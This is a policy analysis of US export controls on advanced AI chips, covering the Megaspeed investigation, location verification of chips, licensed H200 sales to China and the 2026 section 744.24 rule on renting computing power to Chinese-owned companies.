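BIS has only about a dozen export control officers worldwide to make such visits. They are stationed at American embassies and consulates, and they check whether goods have arrived and whether the stated user has them. Grunewald and Fist found that a single officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region that includes Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, through which most of the alleged routes ran. Their median estimate was 140,000 smuggled chips, enough to fill 17,500 eight-chip servers.

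Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security says BIS suffers from "chronic underresourcing". According to CyberScoop, he noted that one shipment of high-end chips had cost more than the agency's annual enforcement budget. The Wire China reports that BIS has been losing staff since the start of 2025. In January 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had forced out two officials who worked on limiting China's technological progress.

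More inspectors would help, but the Supermicro case suggests that they would also need to test the servers, because an officer who only counts boxes and reads serial numbers may be counting replicas. Choosing a sample of servers, connecting them and running a test would take longer, so each officer could visit fewer sites. I still expect ten thorough visits to find more than thirty quick ones would when the company being inspected knows that the inspector is coming.

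### Checking a chip's location remotely

A chip that could prove where it is would save the officer the trip. The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

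maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A slow reply is harder to interpret, since the chip may be in China or just on a congested network. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be but can't locate a missing one.

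Replicas would have had trouble passing this check, because an empty case can't sign a random number, even if it carries a label taken from a real server. If Company-1's servers had been required to report every month, Supermicro might have known by early summer 2025 that hundreds of them weren't responding. It would have been too late to recover those servers, but Supermicro could still have refused the next order, and the alleged scheme depended on repeat orders over two years.

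A server's failure to report would be a red flag, but it could have an innocent explanation, as any red flag can. The servers may be in storage, or the data centre may keep them off the internet for security. But few honest customers would leave hundreds of new AI servers unconnected for months, and those who did could invite an inspector. BIS could then send its few officers to the sites that had failed to report.

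Location checks also have limits. Someone might extract the secret key from a chip and use it in another machine. Chips already sold may not support the method, or may need new software that a smuggler would not install. A company in Beijing could also rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip would pass every location check because it is in Malaysia.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that could estimate a chip's location in this way. Customers can choose whether to install it, so although it can help an honest data centre keep track of its equipment, it is of little use against smugglers unless sellers or governments require it.

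Nvidia has opposed mandatory controls in its hardware. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches and back doors would give hackers a way in. That argument is stronger against a switch that can disable a chip than against a signed reply that discloses only a rough distance, but customers may not believe the signed reply is safer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for location tracking. Foreign buyers with similar worries could turn to Chinese chips.

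Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version the same month. As introduced, the bill would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Companies would also have to tell BIS promptly of any credible information that a chip had been moved to an unauthorised place or user, or tampered with. American companies currently have no general duty to report such information or suspicious export requests.

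## What happened when the warning signs were already known?

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, in 2024, but did not restrict sales to it by name until November 2026. Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's bigger customers, and investigators suspected that some of its chips were ending up in China. The company denies wrongdoing, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). As of 8 December 2026, US prosecutors had not announced charges against it.

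In this case, officials had noticed something by 2024, and Nvidia knew by May 2025 at the latest that officials were looking into it. In most of the smuggling cases that reached court, the question is instead whether a seller noticed the red flags.

### From a games company to the Entity List

Megaspeed was formed in 2023, when it split from 7Road, a Chinese games company with state-backed investors. It quickly bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of a New York Times investigation. It bought most of them through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States had sanctioned for aiding China's military. The chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Tom's Hardware later described Megaspeed as Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

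Megaspeed has reportedly bought more than 136,000 processors since 2023, for between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). At eight processors and about 10 kilowatts per server, the processors would need roughly 170 megawatts before cooling, and BIS recommends a closer look at any data centre that can run 10 megawatts.

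Commerce opened its investigation after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The departments have not described the activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia may have had an earlier hint. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told Congress that US authorities had sought records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, though he did not identify which ones.

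The two departments say Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August.

The affair became public in October 2025, when the New York Times published its investigation. Within days, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Secretary, calling it "yet another case of diversion" and asking the department to look into a company it had already been investigating since the previous year (Cotton, 2025). Cherney reported for Reuters that Singapore's police had confirmed they were investigating suspected breaches of Singapore's laws.

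BIS finally added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, including basic items such as cables, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS did not state that any diversion had taken place. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

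Prosecutors unsealed the new charges in the Supermicro case on 8 December. The US Department of Justice alleges that the defendants diverted servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others, and that some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. The new defendant, Shuwei Shao, allegedly also financed server purchases for Megaspeed (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Megaspeed is not a defendant. Shao is a fugitive, so the allegations may first be tested in court at the trial of Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty.

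Megaspeed says it cooperated with the US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full count would be good evidence in the company's favour if someone switched the machines on to confirm they were real, since prosecutors say the conspirators in the Supermicro case showed auditors replicas.

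### What the red flags would have shown

Several of the known facts match BIS's official warning signs, but BIS did not publish its list for AI chips until May 2025, about two years after Megaspeed started buying.

| Warning sign | What is known about Megaspeed | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Little business background, and no advanced chips before October 2022 | It began in 2023 | So did many other AI cloud companies |
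| Doubt about where the ultimate parent is headquartered | It came out of a Chinese company, and its ownership was unclear to Nvidia | The new owners had really separated it from 7Road |
| Orders that do not fit the buyer | It had no revenue when Nvidia reviewed it, and went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips | Investors or lenders paid for the expansion |
| A cloud company that cannot rule out users headquartered in China | Its data centres appeared to serve customers in China remotely | Renting out computing power to them was often legal at the time |

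A reporter for The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* visited the Singapore office and found only two employees. That looks odd for a company with billions of dollars' worth of equipment, but it is weaker evidence than the facts in the table because the servers were in other countries and contractors can run them.

Ownership mattered most because of the licence requirement that took effect in November 2023 for companies with a Chinese parent. If Megaspeed's real owners were in China after that, sales to it needed a licence even if every server stayed in Malaysia and every customer was Malaysian. Otherwise, Nvidia and the server makers could generally supply its Malaysian data centres without a licence for much of this period.

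Nvidia looked at Megaspeed's ownership when it reviewed the company as a prospective customer. Teter told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that neither the lack of revenue nor the lack of a clear ownership structure raised serious concerns, according to Reuters. The size of Megaspeed's later orders makes that judgement harder to defend, though it might be fair for an ordinary start-up, since new companies often have no revenue and complicated investors. A thorough inquiry into the owners, with visits to every data centre, might have cost half a million dollars, or about 0.01% of what Megaspeed reportedly spent.

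The use of Inspur's American subsidiary was another reason to ask questions. It was not necessarily a violation, because Entity List restrictions on a company do not normally extend to its separate subsidiaries.

The fourth sign in the table is the most ambiguous. News reports often conflate the two parts of the suspicion against Megaspeed. Moving restricted chips to China without a licence was illegal throughout. Until BIS changed the rules in November 2026, letting a company in Beijing use chips in Malaysia over the internet was generally legal unless one of the older clauses on weapons or intelligence applied. A data centre full of Chinese customers would therefore have raised BIS's red flag without showing that any chips had been moved to China. It might even have suggested that the chips were still in the data centre, because a company can't rent out servers it has already shipped to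 China.

### June or October?

Accounts conflict on when Nvidia made its "no sell" decision on Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice departments date it to June 2025, and Nvidia has also said that it chose to stop selling to the company then. When he testified on 2 December 2026, Teter could not recall a June block. He said he ordered one in October 2025, after an Nvidia team could not complete a physical check at a site in Malaysia, according to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026). People at the site told the team that the Malaysian authorities were doing their own inspection and wanted the equipment left in place.

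Both dates could be right, for example if Nvidia's sales staff informally stopped taking orders in June and Teter made the ban formal in October. If sales continued in between, Megaspeed would have bought about $520 million worth in those four months, assuming its reported purchases were spread evenly over three years. They probably were not, so the true figure could be far higher or close to zero.

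It is also unclear how much the block covered. Megaspeed had bought most of its early chips through a server maker, and Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers that supply Southeast Asia about the block, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority. A server maker that had not heard about the block could have kept filling Megaspeed's orders in good faith. Nvidia also blocked Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, and since November it has blocked other companies linked to Alice Huang.

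The committee also criticised Teter for indicating that, in 2025, he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Whether he was wrong depends on how many chips Nvidia had looked for. A clerical error would be a reasonable first guess if its staff had checked 5,000 chips and could not account for 50, but they should have assumed smuggling if they had asked to see 50 and found none. Even 50 chips could matter to a military user that only wants to run trained models.

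### Nvidia's contacts with Commerce

In November 2026 the New York Times reported that Commerce's investigation of Megaspeed had halted suddenly after months of work, according to the opening of the story quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). According to unnamed officials, Teter contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said he had permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises the report as saying that the case later moved to the Justice Department at that department's request. After Teter called Kessler, someone also told investigators to clear any contact with Nvidia through him. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call*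 (2026) says Commerce has not disclosed who gave that instruction.

Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". In their joint statement, the two departments describe an ordinary handover, in which Commerce inspected the company and prosecutors then took over the criminal side.

Teter confirmed in his testimony that he made contact, but his version is milder. He learned by email of a meeting at which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and two other senior Nvidia executives discussed Singapore's investigation with Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer. He understood that the executives wanted him to find out what was happening. He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer himself, and then to Kessler, who referred him to the enforcement staff. The staff replied that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

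A company under scrutiny may ask officials what is going on, and on Teter's account these officials properly refused to tell him. The instruction about contacts is more worrying, because Nvidia held the sales records that the investigators needed. If they had to go through a senior political appointee for each record, the work would slow down even if he approved every request. However, agencies often pause their own inquiries when prosecutors take over, to avoid interfering with the criminal case. The order of events would help to show whether that happened here: the halt looks like a handover if the Justice Department asked for the case before anybody restricted the investigators, but Commerce has more to explain if the restriction came first.

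Jensen Huang left his post as chief executive after revelations that included an affair with Alice Huang, and the board reinstated him on the day BIS listed Megaspeed. The relationship matters to the inquiry because he attended the meeting that led to Teter's call. Asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to her, Teter said that one "must consider the possibility". Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Teter testified that he told Jensen Huang about the sales block "right away", whereas Jensen Huang had testified that he learned of it "quite a bit later".

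Paoletto (2026) reports in *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* that Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" about national security and Nvidia's chips. The phrase resembles part of the EAR's test for knowledge, but Mast was describing how Huang had answered questions, not making a legal finding. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law. The exact date Huang heard about the block may matter less for Nvidia's liability than it does politically, because BIS can attribute what Teter and other employees knew to the company.

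### Seeing a sign and acting on it

The parties to the Megaspeed case knew different things, and better lists of red flags would have helped only some of them.

Some of the server makers may not have seen the problem. A company selling to Megaspeed in the summer of 2025 might not have known that BIS had asked Nvidia for records, that agents had inspected Megaspeed, or that Nvidia had stopped selling to it. The company could have noticed Megaspeed's unclear ownership, but its own supplier, Nvidia, had looked at the ownership and found it acceptable.

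Nvidia's first review was a different kind of mistake, if it was a mistake at all. Its staff had the relevant facts and decided they were not serious. Adding another red flag to BIS's list would not have changed that decision, because the list already included lack of business background. A firm rule might have changed it, such as a ban on filling large orders of advanced chips for any customer that will not name its ultimate owners.

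By the summer of 2025, the main problem was a failure to act on the warning signs. Commerce was worried enough to send agents to Singapore in June, but it did not list Megaspeed until 17 months later. The legal standard is unlikely to have been the obstacle, since BIS needs only a reasonable belief that a company poses a significant risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but that "commerce has the pen" (Stanciuc 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). A majority of the listing committee can add a name, but Bessent's remark suggests that little happens until Commerce drafts the rule. Commerce denies a report that Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the delay.

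Waiting can be legitimate, because a listing can ruin a cloud company that turns out to be innocent, and prosecutors may not want to alert a suspect. Agents let PerkinElmer's spark gaps travel to Pakistan for a similar reason, but the spark gaps had been disabled, and nobody has suggested that Megaspeed's processors were. Megaspeed also knew about the investigation from June 2025, when agents questioned its chief executive, so secrecy can't explain much of the delay after that.

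Trade policy might explain the timing. Megaspeed's listing was the first addition to the Entity List since October 2025. In November 2025, BIS suspended the affiliates rule as part of its deal with China. Commerce has not cited trade policy as a reason, and Senator Pete Ricketts has said that the department still owes Congress an explanation.

BIS could also have taken the gentler step of sending Nvidia and each of the main server makers an "is informed" notice that they needed a licence to supply Megaspeed. A notice can go out in days, and Megaspeed could still have received chips if it satisfied the licensing officers. The notices would also have reached sellers who had not heard of Nvidia's private decision. The departments do not mention such a notice in their account of their actions.

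The listing still cuts off spare parts and updates for equipment that Megaspeed already has, and it warns sellers who don't read news about Nvidia. But it can't recover any chips that went to China before November 2026, and the people behind a listed company can set up another one.

### Licensed sales of the H200 to China

While Commerce was deciding how to handle a company suspected of having Chinese customers, it was also preparing to let Chinese companies buy some of the same chips. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200, and BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026.

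The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily, with 15,832 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits. BIS reviews each application for chips under the limits on its merits, provided that the exporter meets a set of conditions, but still presumes denial for chips over either limit.

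| Condition | What it guards against | Who has to supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips | Chips that are faster than the exporter declared | The laboratory |
| The buyer has know-your-customer (KYC) procedures | Unauthorised people using the chips remotely | The Chinese buyer |
| The application identifies remote users from certain countries of concern | Hidden customers | The exporter, relying on the buyer |
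| Sales to China stay below half of US sales of the same chip, measured in processing performance, and do not hold up American orders | Shortages for American customers | The exporter |

The laboratory test is the hardest condition to cheat on, because a chip runs at the same speed whoever owns it. It would have been useful against a scheme like Sophgo's, but the H200's speed is not in dispute. Chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States to reach the laboratory, so the test also lets the government collect the 25 per cent import tariff that Trump imposed that month on the H200 and some other chips.

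The know-your-customer (KYC) condition addresses the real risk, that a licensed buyer will let the Chinese army or an intelligence agency use its chips, but it relies on the buyer to do the checking. A cloud company in Hangzhou knows far more about its customers than Nvidia does, so it is in the best position to notice a military one. It also has the least reason to tell Washington, because it could lose its licence and get into serious trouble with Beijing.

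Chinese companies also helped shape the terms. Teter testified that Kessler sent him draft security conditions for H200 sales in early 2026 and that he passed them to prospective buyers, including Alibaba and ByteDance. He combined their edits and joined a call with several US agencies to explain the buyers' position. The House committee described this as Chinese military companies helping to write American security rules. A kinder reading is that Commerce wanted to know which terms buyers would accept, because if every buyer rejects a condition, there are no sales and no oversight. But it is unwise to rely heavily on companies to say how strictly they should be checked.

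Representative Ro Khanna asked Teter about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply some of the customer screening only to purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter could not recall the final threshold, and said that more detailed checks on smaller users might lead cloud companies to reject the terms. At the roughly $30,000 per chip that Chinese universities have paid for restricted chips, $1 billion buys about 33,000 of them. If the threshold applied to rented computing, at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, $1 billion would rent about 45,000 chips for a year. Either way, the threshold would cover only the country's largest AI developers, and an army unit that wanted to run a finished model on a few servers would fall far below it.

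The committee also asked about Maginfra and New Matrix, which it describes as reported fronts for Chinese companies. Teter confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use the two firms as facilitators for H200 sales. Using an intermediary is legal and common, but it raises the question of who will end up with the goods. When members asked about reports that the firms might be fronts for smuggling, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered.

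He was partly right, since the Chinese army can also use models that an approved buyer has trained. But that is an argument against selling the chips at all. Once BIS has decided to license some buyers and not others, the KYC condition is supposed to prevent an approved company from transferring chips to a military institute, and such a transfer can violate the EAR even if the chips never leave China.

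Teter said that Nvidia shipped a relatively small number of H200s to China before shipments stopped, so few of these chips can have been diverted so far. He knew of no Nvidia checks inside China on where they ended up, had not started any himself, and could not recall whether the licences required follow-up inspections. US officials can't easily check for themselves, because they need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site there. If a licensed buyer hands a server to the military, the first red flag will probably appear in the buyer's own records.

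## Can red flags and end-use clauses reach rented computing?

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may be able to rent one. Until November 2026, such rentals generally required no US licence, because BIS did not regard renting out computing power as an export.

### Why renting was not an export

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

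The EAR regulate the movement of goods, software and technology, but renting a server does not move it. BIS likewise did not treat a foreign customer's use of a program on an American server as an export, as long as the customer could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

From November 2023, an American company needed a licence to sell ten H100 AI chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, but the subsidiary could rent 10,000 of them from a Malaysian company without a licence.

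The clauses on weapons and military intelligence still applied. An American at a cloud company who knew that a customer was designing missiles could not support the work without a licence, even though the rental was not an export. BIS applied the same clauses to AI training in its May 2025 statement, but a provider seldom knows what a customer's model is for.

BIS had tried a broader approach in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. The rule was also meant to limit China's use of offshore data centres, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) notes.

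### The 2024 proposal for checks on cloud customers

The first US plan for checking cloud customers was a response to foreign hackers, who had been renting American servers, launching attacks from them and disappearing before investigators could identify them. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI added a requirement to report large training runs.

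In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule to carry out both orders. It would have required US providers of infrastructure as a service to establish who their foreign customers were and who owned them, keep records of details such as payment methods and internet addresses, and make their foreign resellers run the same checks. If a provider knew that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, it would have had to report this to the Commerce Department.

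BIS had not finalised the proposal when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order stayed in force, but BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule on customer checks since.

Under the proposal, officials would have learned more about who was renting American computing power. But it covered only US providers and their resellers, so it would have done little about the Malaysian company.

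### Chinese companies that rented chips abroad

Several news organisations have documented such rentals. In August 2024 Reuters examined Chinese tender documents and found that universities and research institutes had sought restricted chips or American AI models through cloud services, mainly Amazon's. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through a Chinese intermediary on an Amazon account with access to A100s and H100s. At $2.50 per chip per hour, that would rent one eight-chip server for about two months.

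In June 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* described a much larger rental. Four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. According to the newspaper, the employer had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, then registered a Malaysian company with local directors and an offshore parent, which made the Chinese ownership harder to see.

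In November 2025 the same newspaper traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data centre in Indonesia. An American server maker partly owned by Inspur had sold them to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. Indosat's customer was INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai. That month the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that Megaspeed was in the same business.

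The rentals appear to have been lawful at the time, provided that the tenants were not working on weapons or for military intelligence, and nobody has shown publicly that they were. The sale of the chips to the data centre was a separate matter. Indosat could buy Blackwell chips without a US licence because it was an Indonesian company in Indonesia, but a data centre with a Chinese parent would have needed one.

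BIS repeated the rule about Chinese parent companies in May 2026. It also told "bona fide" data centre operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* treats this as some comfort for operators, under the cautious heading "Safe Harbor?".

### What section 744.24 requires

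Section 744.24 of the EAR, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will rent them out in a certain way. BIS relied on the fact that the EAR still apply to these chips after they leave the United States, and did not declare that renting out computing power is an export. Wiley therefore says that BIS has narrowed its old position without entirely overturning it.

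The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence if a supplier has "knowledge" that advanced chips are for a data centre, in any country, that will give a "significant" amount of computing power, directly or through somebody else, to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The clause covers chips, servers and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

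This is a catch-all clause in form, since it depends on what the supplier knows about the end use. The supplier needs to know, or be aware of a high probability, that the data centre will rent enough computing power to companies with a Chinese parent, but it doesn't need to know anything about weapons. The clause also covers running a finished model, so nobody has to work out whether a customer is training one.

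BIS says data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who directly and indirectly owns them. That is stricter than BIS's general guidance, which usually lets an exporter that sees no red flags rely on what the customer says.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across the chips. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, 15,832, so the limit in H100s is:

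12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold with its 758th H100. That is about 95 eight-chip servers, which draw a little under one megawatt before cooling. A data centre using Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, crosses it with 334 chips.

The limit is low for a data centre but high enough to matter for AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, on Nvidia's H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. The same training would take about five months on 758 such chips. The largest models need far more computing. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would exceed the threshold more than sixfold, while Shenzhen University's account was far below it.

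The threshold measures how much computing power customers can use at once, not how much they use in total. A company that rents 750 chips for a year gets the same amount of computing as one that rents 3,000 for three months, but only the second needs a data centre with a licence. A customer willing to wait can therefore do quite a lot of computing below the threshold.

An operator can't avoid the limit just by spreading chips over several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might count them together, and whether to separate the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest.

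The clause also applies if the use changes later. Suppose a data centre buys chips for Thai customers and then starts renting them to companies from Shanghai. If the data centre is going to exceed the threshold, whoever makes the change, such as its owner or operator, needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the clause. The EAR normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but suppliers can't use this exemption if they know of the forbidden use.

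BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.24 case by case. In principle, this gives a Chinese company a better chance of renting a B200 in Malaysia than of buying one for use in China, where BIS applies a presumption of denial.

Data centres already above the threshold before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from its effective date, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". An operator in Jakarta would worry about losing its supply of new Nvidia chips, even if it didn't worry much about an American fine. BIS allows 30 days for some shipments that were already on their way.

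BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception spares Chinese shopping and video apps that rent servers abroad. But a provider that relies on it has to know what the chips are doing, which the rest of the clause does not require, and the same H100s can recommend videos and train a language model on the same day.

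### A data centre crosses the threshold

A hypothetical Malaysian company in Johor bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks. It now begins renting its spare chips to Chinese customers.

| Date | New rental | Chips rented to Chinese customers | Total TPP | Licence needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 400 to a robotics company in Shenzhen | 400 | 6,332,800 | No |
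| January 2027 | 300 to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company | 700 | 11,082,400 | No |
| March 2027 | 100 more to the robotics company | 800 | 12,665,600 | Yes |

In March the operator could let the robotics company have 57 more chips and stay just under the limit. It would need a licence before supplying the full hundred. It would know this only if it had found out that the Singaporean customer's parent is in Beijing. If it took that customer for a local company, it would count 500 chips and see no problem. Whether it had broken the rule would then depend on what it knew about the parent or had avoided learning.

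The table counts the two customers together. This is the cautious approach because BIS's explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. If each customer had its own limit, a data centre could serve ten unrelated Chinese companies with 700 chips each without ever needing a licence.

A second site could bring the date forward. If the operator had another 100 chips serving Chinese customers in a linked data centre in Indonesia, it would reach 800 in January. But if the Beijing company used its 300 chips only to recommend videos, the operator could presumably leave them out and would still be below the threshold in March.

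### Licences for five more countries

BIS also extended the ordinary licence requirement, which depends on where the chips are going, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The operator in Johor would need a licence for its next order of H100s even if it rented every chip to a Malaysian bank. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

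Companies with an American parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The next table compares the position before and after the rule. It assumes that nobody involved knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use.

| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
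| A Chinese company buys H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia | Licence needed since November 2023 | Licence needed |
| A Malaysian company buys H100s to serve Malaysian customers | No licence | Licence needed |
| An American company buys H100s for its data centre in Malaysia, to serve American customers | No licence | No licence, but the supplier must report |
| A Japanese company buys 1,000 H100s for Japan, to rent to a company from Hangzhou | No licence | Licence needed under section 744.24 |
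| The same Japanese company buys 500 H100s for the same purpose | No licence | No licence |
| A data centre in Virginia rents 1,000 H100s to a company from Hangzhou | No licence | Apparently no licence |

The last row shows a surprising gap. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not cover a chip that an American company buys and keeps in Virginia. BIS describes the restrictions as applying to "overseas" data centres. A Chinese company that loses access to chips in Johor might therefore try to rent some in the United States, where officials could at least question the provider and inspect its records more easily.

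### What a provider can observe

A cloud company is better able to apply section 744.24 than the older weapons clauses because it can usually find out who its customers are and how much computing they rent, though either fact can be misleading.

| What the provider can learn | How | What may mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's identity | Contract, business licence, company register | A front company with genuine papers |
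| Its owners | Registers, annual reports, a signed declaration | Offshore holding companies and owners on paper only |
| Who pays | Bank details and invoices | A parent that pays through a company elsewhere |
| The amount of computing | Number of chips and hours | Chips that the customer rents under other names or from other providers |
| The pattern of use | Power, network traffic and storage | Different kinds of work that look alike |

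Payment and quantity are most useful together. A customer that rents 1,000 chips for 60 days uses 1.44 million chip-hours, which cost $3.6 million at $2.50 each. If the customer is a four-month-old company with two employees, the provider should ask where the money comes from. It may come from a well-known investment fund or from an undisclosed parent company in Beijing.

A cloud provider can use its own meters to learn something about the type of work a customer is doing, without reading any of the customer's data. Training a large model typically keeps all the chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them and large files saved at intervals. Running a finished model for the public involves more traffic with the outside world, which rises and falls with users' daily routines. The difference has become less clear because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt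 millions of problems and rewarding the good answers. While the model works on the problems, the servers behave much as they do when it is answering users.

The provider can't tell from any of this what a model is for. It might learn more if a customer accidentally disclosed its purpose, for example by asking a support engineer for help with radar images, but a careful military customer would not ask such questions.

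The threshold therefore doesn't replace the older clauses. An army unit that wants to run a finished model can manage with a few servers, far below 758 chips. Section 744.24 doesn't apply to a rental that small, and the clauses on weapons and military intelligence apply only if somebody recognises the customer or learns the purpose. BIS's eleventh red flag for AI chips, about cloud companies that can't rule out Chinese users, gives a chip seller a reason to inquire but doesn't help the cloud company recognise a military customer.

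### Resellers, split accounts and privacy

Many customers rent from a reseller, which leases a block of chips from a data centre and divides it among its own clients. Only the reseller knows who those clients are. Section 744.24 covers "indirect" access, so the data centre can't ignore the clients, but it has to rely on the reseller's answers about them. Chip makers have the same problem with distributors. However, the data centre can require names and audits in the contract and switch off the service if the reseller refuses, which a chip maker can't do after delivery.

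A customer might also spread its work over several accounts. If the accounts are all at one data centre, the operator has a fair chance of noticing that supposedly separate customers share a payer, an administrator or a private network. If they are with different companies, no provider sees the total. For example, a Chinese developer that rents 700 chips from each of five unconnected providers has 3,500 chips but is below the threshold at each provider.

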